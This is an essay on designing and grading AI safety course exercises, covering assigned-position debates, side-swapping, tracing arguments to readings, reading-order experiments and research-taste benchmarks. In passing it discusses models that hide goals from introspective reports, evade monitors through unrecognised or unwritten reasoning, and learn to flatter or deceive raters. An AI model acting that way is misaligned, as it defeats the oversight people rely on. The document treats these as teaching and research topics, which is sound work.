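A participant who is assigned a position may have to argue for a view she rejects. BlueDot's *Context Week* included debates with assigned positions. Its 24 participants, some exploring AI safety and others already working in it, met in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Besides debating, they read primary sources, discussed them in small groups, and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. BlueDot called the week an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. Assigned positions seem well suited to such a mixed group because a newcomer can contradict a practitioner without claiming to know better.

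An organiser can assign sides by lot or against participants' own views. Oakland University (2024) recommends finding out each student's side by a show of hands or a secret ballot, then assigning the opposite view. Undecided students can form a third team that records the debate. In a field as small as alignment, the secret ballot is safer, because some participants may hope to work for others in the room. Drawing lots works better when most participants agree. If seven people out of eight prefer interpretability and the organiser reverses everyone, one person has to defend it against seven.

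### How the motion decides what people learn

University of Waterloo (2017) advises instructors to choose propositions with at least two sides that evidence can reasonably support, and to prefer simple propositions with complex arguments. A proposition comparing agendas should also prevent either team from winning by discussing only one agenda.

"Interpretability will lead to safe AI" fails this test. The opposition can win by pointing to one gap, such as a company that ignores its auditors, without ever mentioning oversight. Participants then learn that interpretability isn't enough by itself, which many interpretability researchers already accept. "Interpretability is worth funding" is just as lopsided in favor of the proposition, which can win by citing a single useful result.

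"The next ten researchers should go to interpretability rather than oversight" is a much better motion. The opposition can admit that interpretability works and still win by showing that oversight would gain more from the same ten people. As with the earlier prompt about a single researcher, both teams have to find out what each agenda lacks.

| Motion | Easiest way to win | What a team can ignore |
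|---|---|---|
| Interpretability will lead to safe AI | Find one gap in the argument | Oversight, and everything interpretability does well |
| Interpretability is worth funding | Find one useful result | Oversight, and the cost of the work |
| The next ten researchers should go to interpretability rather than oversight | Show that ten people would achieve more on your side | Very little about either agenda |

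The designer should also specify who the ten researchers are and which kind of interpretability they would do. Otherwise, a team can win by assuming that the researchers have already trained in its agenda, or by attacking full reverse-engineering while its opponents defend simple monitoring tools. The number of researchers also matters, because ten people would be a big addition to a small agenda such as pragmatic interpretability but hardly noticeable in one that already has 500.

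For a second debate, the facilitator can add a premise to the same motion:

> Suppose that by 2028 the most capable models do most of their difficult reasoning without writing it down. Should the next ten researchers go to interpretability rather than oversight?

A team that gives exactly the same speech as before should be able to explain why the premise makes no difference.

### How arguing a side changes belief

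People who argue for a position tend to persuade themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured this among 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The competitions assigned sides at random, so any later difference in belief between the two sides had to come from the assignment. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research.

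Just before the speeches, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain statements, each of which would help one side, were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that over 35 per cent of UK respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposition was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

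After fifteen minutes of preparation, each side was more inclined to believe the facts that suited it, with an average gap of 7.2 percentage points between the sides. Their confidence, measured by estimates of the chances of teams in other rooms, differed by 5.9 points. An hour of debate produced no clear convergence on either measure, although debaters at the online competitions could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterward, up from 2.8. About 80 per cent of the gap on facts that remained after the debates was still there the next day. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters showed about half the usual gap on facts, but their gap in confidence was no smaller.

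These effects are about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, but even a small shift can reverse a close ranking, as it did in the earlier matrix of threats. Taking a side also seems to have made the debaters somewhat less accurate. Judges who answered the same questions without defending a side had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65 per cent for the debaters, though the judges may have known more.

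A facilitator who wants to know what participants thought before the debate therefore has to ask before they learn their sides, because some of the change happens while they prepare. The persistence of the change to the next day also matters when a course combines debates with career planning, as Context Week did by having participants draft career memos. Somebody who defends oversight on Tuesday and plans her career on Wednesday might still be partly influenced by the side she was assigned, so it would be wise to have her argue both sides first.

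The effect of advocacy also depends on what a person believed beforehand. A classroom experiment published in 1999 randomly assigned students in three courses to debate for or against their own opinion. Students who argued for their own opinion showed *biased assimilation*, meaning they read mixed evidence as support for what they already thought. Arguing against their own opinion reduced this tendency.

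The results of the two experiments are consistent. Advocacy pulls people towards the side they defend, which makes them more extreme if they already held that view and more moderate if they didn't. Schwardmann and his colleagues saw a sign of this among the debaters. Before the debates, people whose politics matched the proposition were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that favoured it, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that the gap narrowed because many debaters had argued against their own leanings.

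Oakland's advice to assign the opposite view therefore has some support. However, becoming more moderate doesn't necessarily mean judging better, because a participant who was right about interpretability at the start would also drift towards the middle.

### Swapping sides

If advocates go wrong because they collect arguments for only one side, they can be made to collect them for both. Schwardmann and his colleagues found that this lopsided effort explained part of the self-persuasion. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe a method that corrects for it. An instructor divides four students into two pairs and takes them through five steps:

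1. Each pair prepares the best case for its assigned position.
2. The pairs present their cases while the others take notes.
3. They argue, asking for evidence and answering attacks.
4. They swap positions and present the best case for the side they have just opposed, adding new facts if they can.
5. They drop both positions and write a joint report, then each takes a test on both sides.

Johnson and colleagues compare this with three alternatives. In a *debate*, a judge decides who presented best. In *concurrence-seeking*, students hold back their disagreements and compromise quickly. In *individual work*, each student studies the material alone. The table gives the average advantage of constructive controversy, with the number of results averaged in brackets.

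| Outcome | Over concurrence-seeking | Over debate | Over individual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.68 (15) | 0.40 (6) | 0.87 (19) |
| Level of reasoning | 0.62 (2) | 1.35 (1) | 0.90 (15) |
| Understanding the other perspective | 0.91 (9) | 0.22 (2) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation to learn more | 0.75 (12) | 0.45 (5) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking one another | 0.24 (8) | 0.72 (6) | 0.81 (3) |

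These figures are *effect sizes*, differences between group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With an effect size of 0.40, the average student in the controversy group does better than about 66 per cent of the debate group.

A designer choosing between an ordinary debate and a swapped one needs the middle column, which has the least evidence behind it. The six results behind the 0.40 varied widely (standard deviation 0.43). Treating them as independent and equally weighted gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.85, so swapping probably helps, but the benefit could be tiny or large. The 1.35 for reasoning should count for very little because it comes from a single result.

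Caution is also warranted because Johnson and colleagues have spent about thirty years on this research and use the method in all their own classes. *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981) found that controversy worked better than both concurrence-seeking and individual study, but the participants in the experiment were sixth-graders, and adults who have chosen a course on AI risk might gain less. DeChurch et al. (2013) provide more independent support. They combined 45 studies of teams and found that how members dealt with a disagreement explained a further 13 per cent of the variation in performance, after allowing for how much they disagreed and about what. That supports using some procedure for handling disagreement, though not this one in particular.

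Johnson and colleagues also warn that the method needs a cooperative setting, because people who are competing tend to reject both an opponent's ideas and the opponent. They stress the skill of criticising someone's idea while making clear that you think the person is competent, and they recommend paraphrasing. A facilitator can enforce at least the paraphrasing by having each speaker restate the last point before answering it.

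The fifth step is the hardest to carry over to alignment. The easiest position for four people to agree on is that the field needs both agendas, which is true but doesn't settle where the ten researchers should work. A group that writes this down has slipped back into concurrence-seeking. It would be better to have the group write a joint statement of the cruxes of their disagreement. The experiments on constructive controversy did not test that substitution, so a designer who makes it can't assume the same effect sizes.

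### Whether debate mostly teaches advocacy

A participant can become a better debater without becoming a better judge of research. In the competitions that Schwardmann and his colleagues studied, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores. Judges who reward persuasion may therefore be rewarding conviction, and a participant risks losing by admitting a weakness in her case. Hiding weaknesses is a bad habit to teach in an alignment course, because people who assess safety need to report them.

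Defenders of debate can reply that someone who only attacks a view never has to look for its best reasons. For example, a participant might consider interpretability hopeless because no tool will ever prove a model safe. If she has to defend it, she needs an argument that doesn't depend on such proof, and she may notice that a tool can justify stopping a release even if it can't justify approving one. She could keep that reason after the debate even if she still ranks interpretability second. TCU's *Debate as a Pedagogical Tool*, a teacher's account based largely on political science classes, makes the related claim that debates work best when students realise their assigned side may be wrong.

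The figures on constructive controversy give this reply some support. Students in controversies understood the other perspective only slightly better than students in debates, by 0.22, so an ordinary debate may already provide most of that benefit. This is weak evidence because it rests on two results. The evidence that debates damage relationships is a little firmer. Controversy beat debate by 0.72 on liking and by 0.92 on social support, each over six results. Those differences matter for a cohort that has to keep meeting for weeks.

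On balance, assigning positions is a good way to produce reasons, but participants should not have to judge between the agendas while they are still defending one. The facilitator should not declare a winner, and should ask participants what they think only after everyone has argued both sides. If the course is graded, some marks could go to participants who accurately state the best opposing reason and say how much it weakens their own case.

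Swapping sides doesn't guarantee original thought, because a participant can defend both sides with arguments taken straight from the readings. To limit this, each pair in the session below must add a reason that the other pair did not give.

### A two-hour session

This plan is for a cohort of eight who have already read about both agendas. The motion is that the next ten researchers should work on interpretability rather than oversight.

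| Minutes | Activity | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | First private ranking | Divide the ten researchers between the agendas and write down your main reason. Nobody knows their side yet. |
| 10–25 | Preparation | The facilitator makes two groups of four and draws sides by lot. Each pair prepares its case. |
| 25–45 | Argument | Each pair speaks for four minutes, then the group argues for twelve. Restate a point before you answer it. |
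| 45–55 | Preparation for the other side | Find at least one good reason that the other pair did not give. |
| 55–75 | Argument with sides swapped | Use the same timings and rules. |
| 75–95 | Joint statement of cruxes | Drop both sides and write down where you still disagree. |
| 95–105 | Second private ranking | Divide the ten researchers again. Give your main reason and say what changed. |
| 105–120 | Discussion | The facilitator shows both sets of numbers without names. |

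If time is short, the facilitator should cut the closing discussion rather than the swap. The numbers can be sent round afterwards, but participants who have defended only one side are likely to leave leaning towards it.

Groups often need help with the joint statement, because they tend to list whatever they argued about most loudly. A simple test can separate the cruxes from the rest:

> For each claim you disagree about, say how many of the ten researchers you would send to interpretability if the claim were true, and how many if it were false. Keep the claim if it changes the answer for at least two of you.

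Suppose a group considers the claim that most faults auditors find with interpretability tools would have escaped human raters, even raters with AI assistance. One member would send 8 researchers to interpretability if the claim were true and 3 if it were false. Another would send 6 if it were true and 2 if it were false. The claim is a crux for both members, and they can discuss what evidence would settle it. A third member would send 5 either way, so her ranking depends on something else. She might think that both agendas are short of computing power rather than people. The group can add that claim to its list.

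The facilitator should compare the final numbers by starting side as well as overall. Suppose all eight participants start by assigning 6 researchers to interpretability. At the end, the four who first defended interpretability average 7 and the four who first defended oversight average 5. The overall average is still 6, but the two halves are now two researchers apart. Since the facilitator drew the sides by lot, the order in which people argued is a likely cause. If both halves had moved from 6 to 5, a better explanation would be an argument that persuaded people on both sides. Eight people are too few to be sure of either explanation, but an organiser who runs the session with ten cohorts can combine the results.

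A participant's written reasons can change even when the number of researchers she assigns doesn't. She might assign 7 to interpretability both times, first because "it lets us see inside models" and later because "auditors don't have enough people to follow up what their tools flag". A partner could check the second reason by asking an auditor.

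## Telling evaluation from repetition in participants' answers

A good answer may come from a participant's own thinking or from memory, and the two kinds of answer can look identical. A grader can begin to tell them apart by checking whether each argument appears in the course readings.

### Tracing arguments to the readings

In 2026 a discussion group on BlueDot's technical course debated whether mechanistic interpretability will lead to safe AI models. Four people were assigned to defend the claim and three to oppose it. A public write-up, *Does Safe AI mean nothing bad can ever happen?*, gives the opposing team's six arguments and cites sources for most of them. BlueDot Impact publishes the titles of the unit's readings, so anyone can compare them with the sources the write-up cites.

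| Opposing argument | Unit readings cited |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a theory that would give a complete understanding of any model, and nobody may ever find one | 1 required, 2 optional |
| Networks mix concepts that matter for safety with unrelated ones | 2 optional |
| Removing the patterns behind bad behaviour would also remove useful abilities | 1 optional |
| The methods do not keep up with the largest models | 2 required, 1 optional |
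| The danger may lie in who has the model, for example after a theft | None |
| A capable model could do the same computation in a way that a monitor does not recognise | 1 required, 1 optional |

Five of the six arguments cite only the unit's readings, and the author acknowledges that the arguments "stand on the syllabus". They draw on eight readings, five of them optional, so at least one person read more than the course required.

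Participants' answers sometimes closely match the reading. The required critique, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), argues that nobody could compress a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. It also describes a 2023 study of a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers worked for months and only partly explained how the model did one task. The team's first and fourth arguments make the same two points. But in the fourth, the team added that an explanation is no use as a safety check if it arrives six months after the model's release. This goes slightly beyond the reading, and a grader should credit it.

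Graders should also trace concessions to their sources. By the end, the two teams nearly agreed that interpretability is one slice of "Swiss cheese", a metaphor for defence in depth. The write-up credits this idea to the team that defended interpretability, but Wiblin's interview with Nanda, which was required reading, already presents the Swiss cheese model as Nanda's own conclusion.

The argument about theft isn't necessarily original just because it has no citation. People in the field often make it, and the group may have met it in an earlier unit. *Necessary, not sufficient*, another version of the same write-up, gives the same six arguments in nearly the same words but cites no sources for them. Someone who counted citations would find five supplied arguments in one version and none in the other.

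It is better to trace where the participant's arguments came from. The grader splits an answer into separate arguments and searches the readings, the notes and the facilitator's remarks for each conclusion and the reason behind it. If the grader finds both, they mark the argument as supplied. Otherwise they mark it as original, which means only that the search did not find both.

The write-up goes furthest beyond the readings in its argument about many interacting systems. Even if interpretability worked perfectly and a company could prove that its model had no hidden goals, another system could send that model a series of harmless-looking requests and combine the results into something harmful. The write-up compares this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which an attacker makes a program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order. Inspecting the safe model would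 reveal nothing wrong, because it is working as intended.

The closest piece on the reading list is *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, an optional reading based on a talk. It argues that advanced systems will do much of their thinking through their environment, so predicting them also requires a model of that environment. The write-up extends this argument from one system and its surroundings to several systems, each safe by itself. That extension may not have come from the debate, though, because *Necessary, not sufficient* describes this part as the author's own work after the session.

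One group's write-up can't show much about the course. The seven people were arguing for assigned positions, so it doesn't show what any of them believed. It also doesn't show which arguments they would have found without the readings. Groups that publish their debates may be unusually keen. The opposing team also had little reason to weigh its arguments against one another, because the motion allowed it to win by finding one gap.

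### Borrowed arguments and original ones

The many-systems argument is original, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between interpretability and scalable oversight, because it applies just as well to a model that human overseers trained and checked with AI assistance. A participant who used it in a ranking exercise could earn full marks for originality without giving a reason for her ranking.

A participant can also evaluate an agenda using only borrowed material:

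> The critique is that nobody can compress a whole model into a short explanation. I accept that, but an auditor looking for one bad behavior doesn't need to explain the whole model. I think the critique is a strong reason against complete reverse-engineering but a weak one against monitoring for a particular danger.

The participant took the argument from a critique in the required reading, but she decided for herself how much it matters and for which kind of interpretability.

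She could go further by applying the same standard to the alternative the critique recommends, *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress those patterns. The critique's author has worked on this approach. In steering, a closely related technique, researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that steering often works less well on tasks that differ somewhat from those used to develop it. The critique faults older methods for similar failures, so a careful reader would want to know whether representation engineering has the same weakness.

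A grader can learn where an argument came from by tracing it. To find out whether a participant can use the argument, the grader has to ask her for something she could not have taken from the readings.

### Changing a premise

The participant divides ten researchers between interpretability and oversight and writes down her main reason. The facilitator then changes a fact that her reason depends on. Barez and colleagues offer a useful hypothetical case in which auditors report finding no deception circuit but have examined only 30 per cent of the model's computations.

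> You assumed that auditors could examine nearly all of a model's computation. If their tools covered only 30 per cent of it, how many of the ten researchers would you assign to interpretability?

A strong answer:

> I would go from 7 to 3. I wanted auditors to use the tools to approve models for release, and a clean result means little if they haven't looked at 70 per cent of the computation. I would keep three people to look for problems in the part we can see.

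A weak answer:

> This is an important limitation, but I would stay at 7. Interpretability is one of several layers of defence, and we need all of them.

The participant's answer is weak because it would read the same whether the tools covered 5 per cent or 95. She could have justified staying at 7 by explaining that she wanted the tools only to stop releases, for which partial coverage may be enough. Someone else might sensibly go up to 9 because new researchers could do most good by extending the coverage.

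Participants may also change their numbers because they think the facilitator wants them to. To check for this, the facilitator can add a premise unrelated to the stated reason, such as a tool that runs in ten minutes instead of twenty. A participant who moves four researchers in response to that premise too is probably trying to please the facilitator.

### Presenting an unfamiliar agenda

If participants have learned to evaluate agendas, they should be able to say something useful about one the course never mentioned. The facilitator has to supply the basic facts, or the exercise will mostly reward people who have read more.

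Barez and colleagues divide interpretability into six orientations, a convenient source of unfamiliar agendas. In *introspective interpretability*, researchers train models to report on their own internal workings, to test whether a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack. None of the titles on BlueDot's list for the interpretability unit mentions this work.

> Some researchers train models to answer questions about their own internal workings. They hope a model can report things about itself that outsiders would struggle to discover. Would you move any of your ten researchers to this work? What would you want to know first?

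A strong answer:

> I would move one. A model with a hidden goal has a reason to leave it out of its report. I would want somebody to train a model to keep a secret, then test whether these methods reveal it. If they do, I would move two more.

A weak answer:

> This is promising because it would help us understand models from the inside. However, it may not scale to more capable systems, and it could create false confidence.

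A quick way to spot the weak answer is to replace its agenda with circuits, probes or natural language autoencoders, since the answer would fit any of them equally well. The strong answer would make no sense for those, because its objection is that the evidence comes from the same model that is under suspicion.

Introspective interpretability is still close to what the participants have studied. The facilitator could test transfer harder by choosing cooperative AI or agent foundations, where objections to interpretability tools are little help. In a course that uses a weighted matrix of threats, participants can add the new agenda as a row. The facilitator should also ask who has come across the agenda before, since a cohort of eight quite likely includes an enthusiast.

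### Asking what would reverse the verdict

> Which result, obtainable within two years, would make you reverse your ranking? How likely is it?

Suppose a participant prefers monitors that read a model's written reasoning to interpretability tools. A strong answer would be:

> I prefer reading the written reasoning because it takes little effort and already catches problems. I would reverse my ranking if new models did more of their thinking without writing it down and the monitors reading it began to miss more problems. I think there is a 40 per cent chance of that by 2028.

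A weak answer would be:

> I would change my mind if interpretability turned out to be more effective.

Participants who give weak answers only restate the opposite ranking, without saying what "more effective" would look like or how anybody would find out. Another common failure is to ask for impossible evidence, such as proof that no future model will ever deceive anyone.

Some evidence of this kind already exists, so the facilitator can check whether participants follow the conditions they set. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The participant should adjust her view a little or explain why the drop is too small to matter, though she doesn't have to reverse her ranking because of one comparison.

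The facilitator can press a participant who favours interpretability in the same way. The participant might say she would change her mind if tools for reading a model's internals did not help automated auditors. According to Barez and colleagues, current tools have not given these auditors clear gains. She might reply that the tools are new, which is reasonable as long as she says how long she would wait before changing her mind.

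A few participants will answer that nothing could reverse their verdict once researchers have fully explained how a network works. Barez and colleagues describe a case that should make them less certain. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned to carry out operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team then found both explanations incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them. All three teams had studied the networks carefully, and the networks were far smaller than any a company would release.

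### Testing the course with the order of its readings

Organisers can also test how much the course itself determines participants' verdicts by randomising the order of the readings. Half the participants read the best case for interpretability and then a critique, while the other half read the same two pieces in reverse order. Everyone then says privately which agenda deserves the next ten researchers. The organisers should choose this answer as the one they will analyse before they start.

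BlueDot's required list puts the critique last, after three other pieces on interpretability, including the interview with Nanda. The interview would be a poor choice for the favourable side because it includes his doubts about the most ambitious version of the agenda. Cammarata's defence of reverse-engineering would contrast more sharply with the critique.

Suppose each group has 60 people. Of those who read the favourable piece first, 39 prefer interpretability (65 per cent), compared with 27 of those who read the critique first (45 per cent). The gap is 20 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between repeated experiments, is

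√(0.65 × 0.35 / 60 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 0.089.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 3 to 37 points. The order probably matters, but the effect could be small or large.

That calculation treats the 120 people as independent. If the organisers assign whole cohorts to one order, or collect the answers after discussion, members of the same cohort will tend to give similar answers. With cohorts of six and a modest correlation of 0.1 between members, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5. The interval then runs from about −1 to 41, which includes zero. Organisers can avoid most of this problem by randomising individuals and collecting their answers before the cohort meets. They can also combine several rounds of the course to get a larger sample, since halving the margin takes four times as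 many people.

If the 20-point gap is real, at least a fifth of participants would have given a different answer had they read the two pieces in the other order. Their verdicts depended on reading order, which is not a reason to favour either agenda. That would be an uncomfortable result for a course that aims to teach evaluation. The organisers could easily test a remedy by having participants write a summary of both pieces before they choose, then running the experiment again to see whether the gap shrinks.

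Finding no gap would be less informative, because participants might have weighed both pieces well or might have taken their verdict from the facilitator, who was the same in both groups.

### Checking the graders

Tracing depends on graders who can agree on what counts as supplied. Suppose two of them independently sort the same 40 arguments:

| | Second grader: supplied | Second grader: original |
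|---|---|---|
| **First grader: supplied** | 24 | 4 |
| **First grader: original** | 4 | 8 |

The two graders agree on 32 of the 40 arguments, or 80 per cent. However, each grader labels 28 arguments, or 70 per cent, as supplied, so they would often agree by chance. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

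(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These graders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 40 arguments, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Both graders put the overall share of supplied arguments at 70 per cent, because their disagreements cancel out. An organiser could use that figure to compare this year's course with last year's. But the graders disagree about a fifth of the individual arguments, so they should ask a participant where an argument came from before telling her it was borrowed.

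The arguments that graders disagree about will often resemble the team's point about deadlines, where a participant has added something to a supplied argument. A third label, "extended", would cover these. The graders should discuss the eight disagreements, write a rule for each kind, and then each mark a new batch on their own. If they re-mark the old batch, they will mostly be remembering what they agreed.

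### Judging answers without an answer key

Graders can check whether an argument appears in the supplied materials, but they have no answer key for whether interpretability deserves more researchers than oversight. Experienced researchers disagree even about much smaller questions.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, agreed about research proposals written by an AI model. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68 per cent for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence.

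Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the pair. When Baig and colleagues counted judgments at every level of confidence, this agreement was 49 per cent after discussion, slightly lower than before. Two graders who talk until they agree may therefore be no closer to anyone else's view. Having them record how sure they are would help, although the 68 per cent figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

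Baig and colleagues also used recordings of the discussions to work out why researchers disagreed:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
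| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the original question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The top two causes account for 44 per cent of cases, and in those both people may have evaluated the proposal well. A facilitator who marks participants down for disagreeing with her ranking would penalise many of them for having different expectations. Misreadings, confusing text and missed earlier work make up another 32 per cent, and she can fairly correct those.

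An AI model may be a poor substitute for a second human grader. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs of proposals, chosen because one proposal in each was clearly preferred. They estimate that human researchers would have matched 77 per cent. Some models' stated probabilities also moved by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. An organiser who uses a model to compare answers should run each comparison in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes.

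Some research judgments can be scored objectively. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and AI models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single processor, and its final score was based on data the person or model had never seen.

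Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The scores measured how well the model's choices had worked, so nobody had to decide whether those choices seemed wise.

A facilitator can describe three completed experiments on an agenda, hide the results, and ask participants which experiment they would run and what they expect it to show. She then reveals all three results. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Participants can practise this by judging a tool that finds 4 per cent more planted goals than its rival, when repeated tests of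 the same tool differ by 5 per cent.

This would teach a useful skill, but participants could be excellent at choosing experiments within an agenda that isn't worth funding. Jaffe and Sherburn say that they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Even when the problem is fixed, a clear score seems to matter a great deal. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be confident of the drop. People who compare agendas have no scoring method and may not even agree on what success would be.

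Skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of the researchers behind it distinguished taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research, and thought it unclear whether a model trained to do well on one hard-to-verify benchmark would improve on others. Organisers who rate participants' research taste face the same uncertainty.

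### Answers written by AI

A participant can paste any of these prompts into a current AI model and, within a minute, get a reason, a revised number and a reversal condition as good as those in the strong examples. A polished take-home answer is therefore weak evidence that the participant evaluated anything. Tracing its arguments to the readings doesn't help, because a model can easily produce arguments that don't appear there.

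Banning participants from using AI in these exercises would be hard to enforce and would rule out some good uses. BlueDot's governance course already suggests an AI model as one source of the strongest argument against a participant's plan. Participants who ask a model for that argument are still evaluating if they decide for themselves how much it matters, but not if they ask the model to decide that too. Their written answers may be identical in either case.

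A short conversation can separate them. The facilitator picks one claim from the written answer and asks about a complication that the answer didn't mention. For the participant who would move one researcher to introspective interpretability, she might ask:

> Suppose the model also confesses to secrets that it doesn't have. Does that change your plan?

A participant who understands her own answer might say that false confessions would waste the auditors' time, so she would want to know how common they are before moving anyone else. One who has only read the answer is more likely to say that false confessions are a limitation but the approach is still valuable. The facilitator should then ask one more question, since people sometimes need a second attempt.

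Conversation is also a good way to find the ordinary mistakes that made researchers disagree in the *TASTE* study. If a participant has misread the prompt or never heard of a relevant experiment, a few minutes of discussion will usually reveal it, whereas a grader who sees only the written answer may mistake it for bad reasoning.

The facilitator still won't learn who thought of the argument. A participant may have got it from an AI model on Monday and understood it thoroughly by Thursday. That is a good outcome for a course meant to teach evaluation, provided she can say under what conditions the argument would fail.

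Questioning eight people for five minutes each would take 40 minutes, a third of a two-hour session. Drawing two names at random each week, without repeats, takes ten minutes per session and reaches everyone in four weeks. The facilitator can let participants keep their written answers in front of them and think for a minute before replying, which helps those who are nervous or speaking a second language. On a video call, a minute is also long enough to consult an AI model in another window. A facilitator who suspects this can ask the participant to explain the reply to a partner, who then asks the next question.

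## Evidence on whether the exercises improve judgment

A course could test whether the exercises improve judgment by asking participants to assess one unfamiliar agenda in the first week and another in the last, then having graders compare the answers without knowing which came first. No alignment course appears to have published results from such a test. The closest evidence is an organiser's opinion. The available figures measure something other than judgment.

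### BlueDot's two 2024 courses

In his review of the June 2024 alignment course for BlueDot Impact, Jones assessed *research taste*, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, mainly from the projects that participants submitted at the end. He thought most people's taste had improved from "poor" to "okay". He assessed critical thinking from interviews and facilitators' feedback, and concluded that the discussions helped somewhat but weren't a very direct way to train it. He thought *deliberate practice*, repeated work on a specific weakness with feedback each time, could help a lot.

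Organisers rarely publish such a modest verdict on their own course, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the projects come at the end of the course, so Jones had no first-week projects to compare them with.

His review also gives figures for earlier courses:

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted projects rated high quality | not given | 42% | 56% |
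| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | not given | 15% | 28% |

The share of participants who finished with a high-quality project nearly doubled between the March and June courses. The comparison exercises are unlikely to be the reason, because both courses used much the same discussion activities. The project phase changed far more. In BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates*, the organisers say that rearranging the cohorts before the March projects was a mistake, and in June they kept each cohort together. They also supplied templates for the proposal and the write-up, showed participants some of the best earlier projects, had them set goals, and told them the marking criteria sooner.

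Jones credits the proposal template with much of the improvement in taste. Several participants told BlueDot Impact's interviewers that they found new and better ideas while filling it in. Perhaps they learned to ask the template's questions for themselves, or only judged their ideas better while they had the template to rely on. Asking the same people for a second proposal a month later, without the template, would help show which.

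The judges changed too. In March, BlueDot used its own staff, facilitators and contacts, while in June it advertised for judges and selected them with a work test. If the new judges were slightly more generous, that could explain the whole rise in quality. If the March judges would have failed a quarter of the projects that the June judges rated high-quality, the June share would fall from 56 per cent to 42 per cent, the same as in March.

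Half of the June participants submitted nothing, so the share of the course capable of a high-quality project could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the non-submitters were capable of one, to 78 per cent, if all of them were. The same calculation for March gives a range of 15 to 79 per cent. The June range falls entirely within the March range, so the figures can't show whether the average participant's judgment was better in June. Neither course had a control group, and the June course was a week longer.

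Even a perfect measure of project quality would cover only part of the skill. Someone can write an excellent explanation of AI debate without asking whether debate deserves more researchers. Projects are also changing. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post titled "Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project". Vibe-coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it. If participants code less, their results may depend more on which question they choose. That would make projects a better test of taste, unless participants let the model choose the question too.

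### What participants remembered

In interviews, BlueDot asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most understood the main idea, including the danger that a model learns to flatter or deceive its raters.

Few could explain how the ratings are used to train the model. The full explanation BlueDot wanted was that people compare pairs of answers, and the comparisons produce a score for each answer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those scores. The original model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much at once.

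A participant who remembers only the gist can explain why anyone would work on scalable oversight, but can't judge a proposal to improve the reward model. Someone who has forgotten that there is a reward model can't say whether it or the raters are causing the problem.

These results probably make the course look better than it is, because none of the drop-outs BlueDot invited replied. The interviews also tested memory of one technique and didn't include an agenda that was new to the participants.

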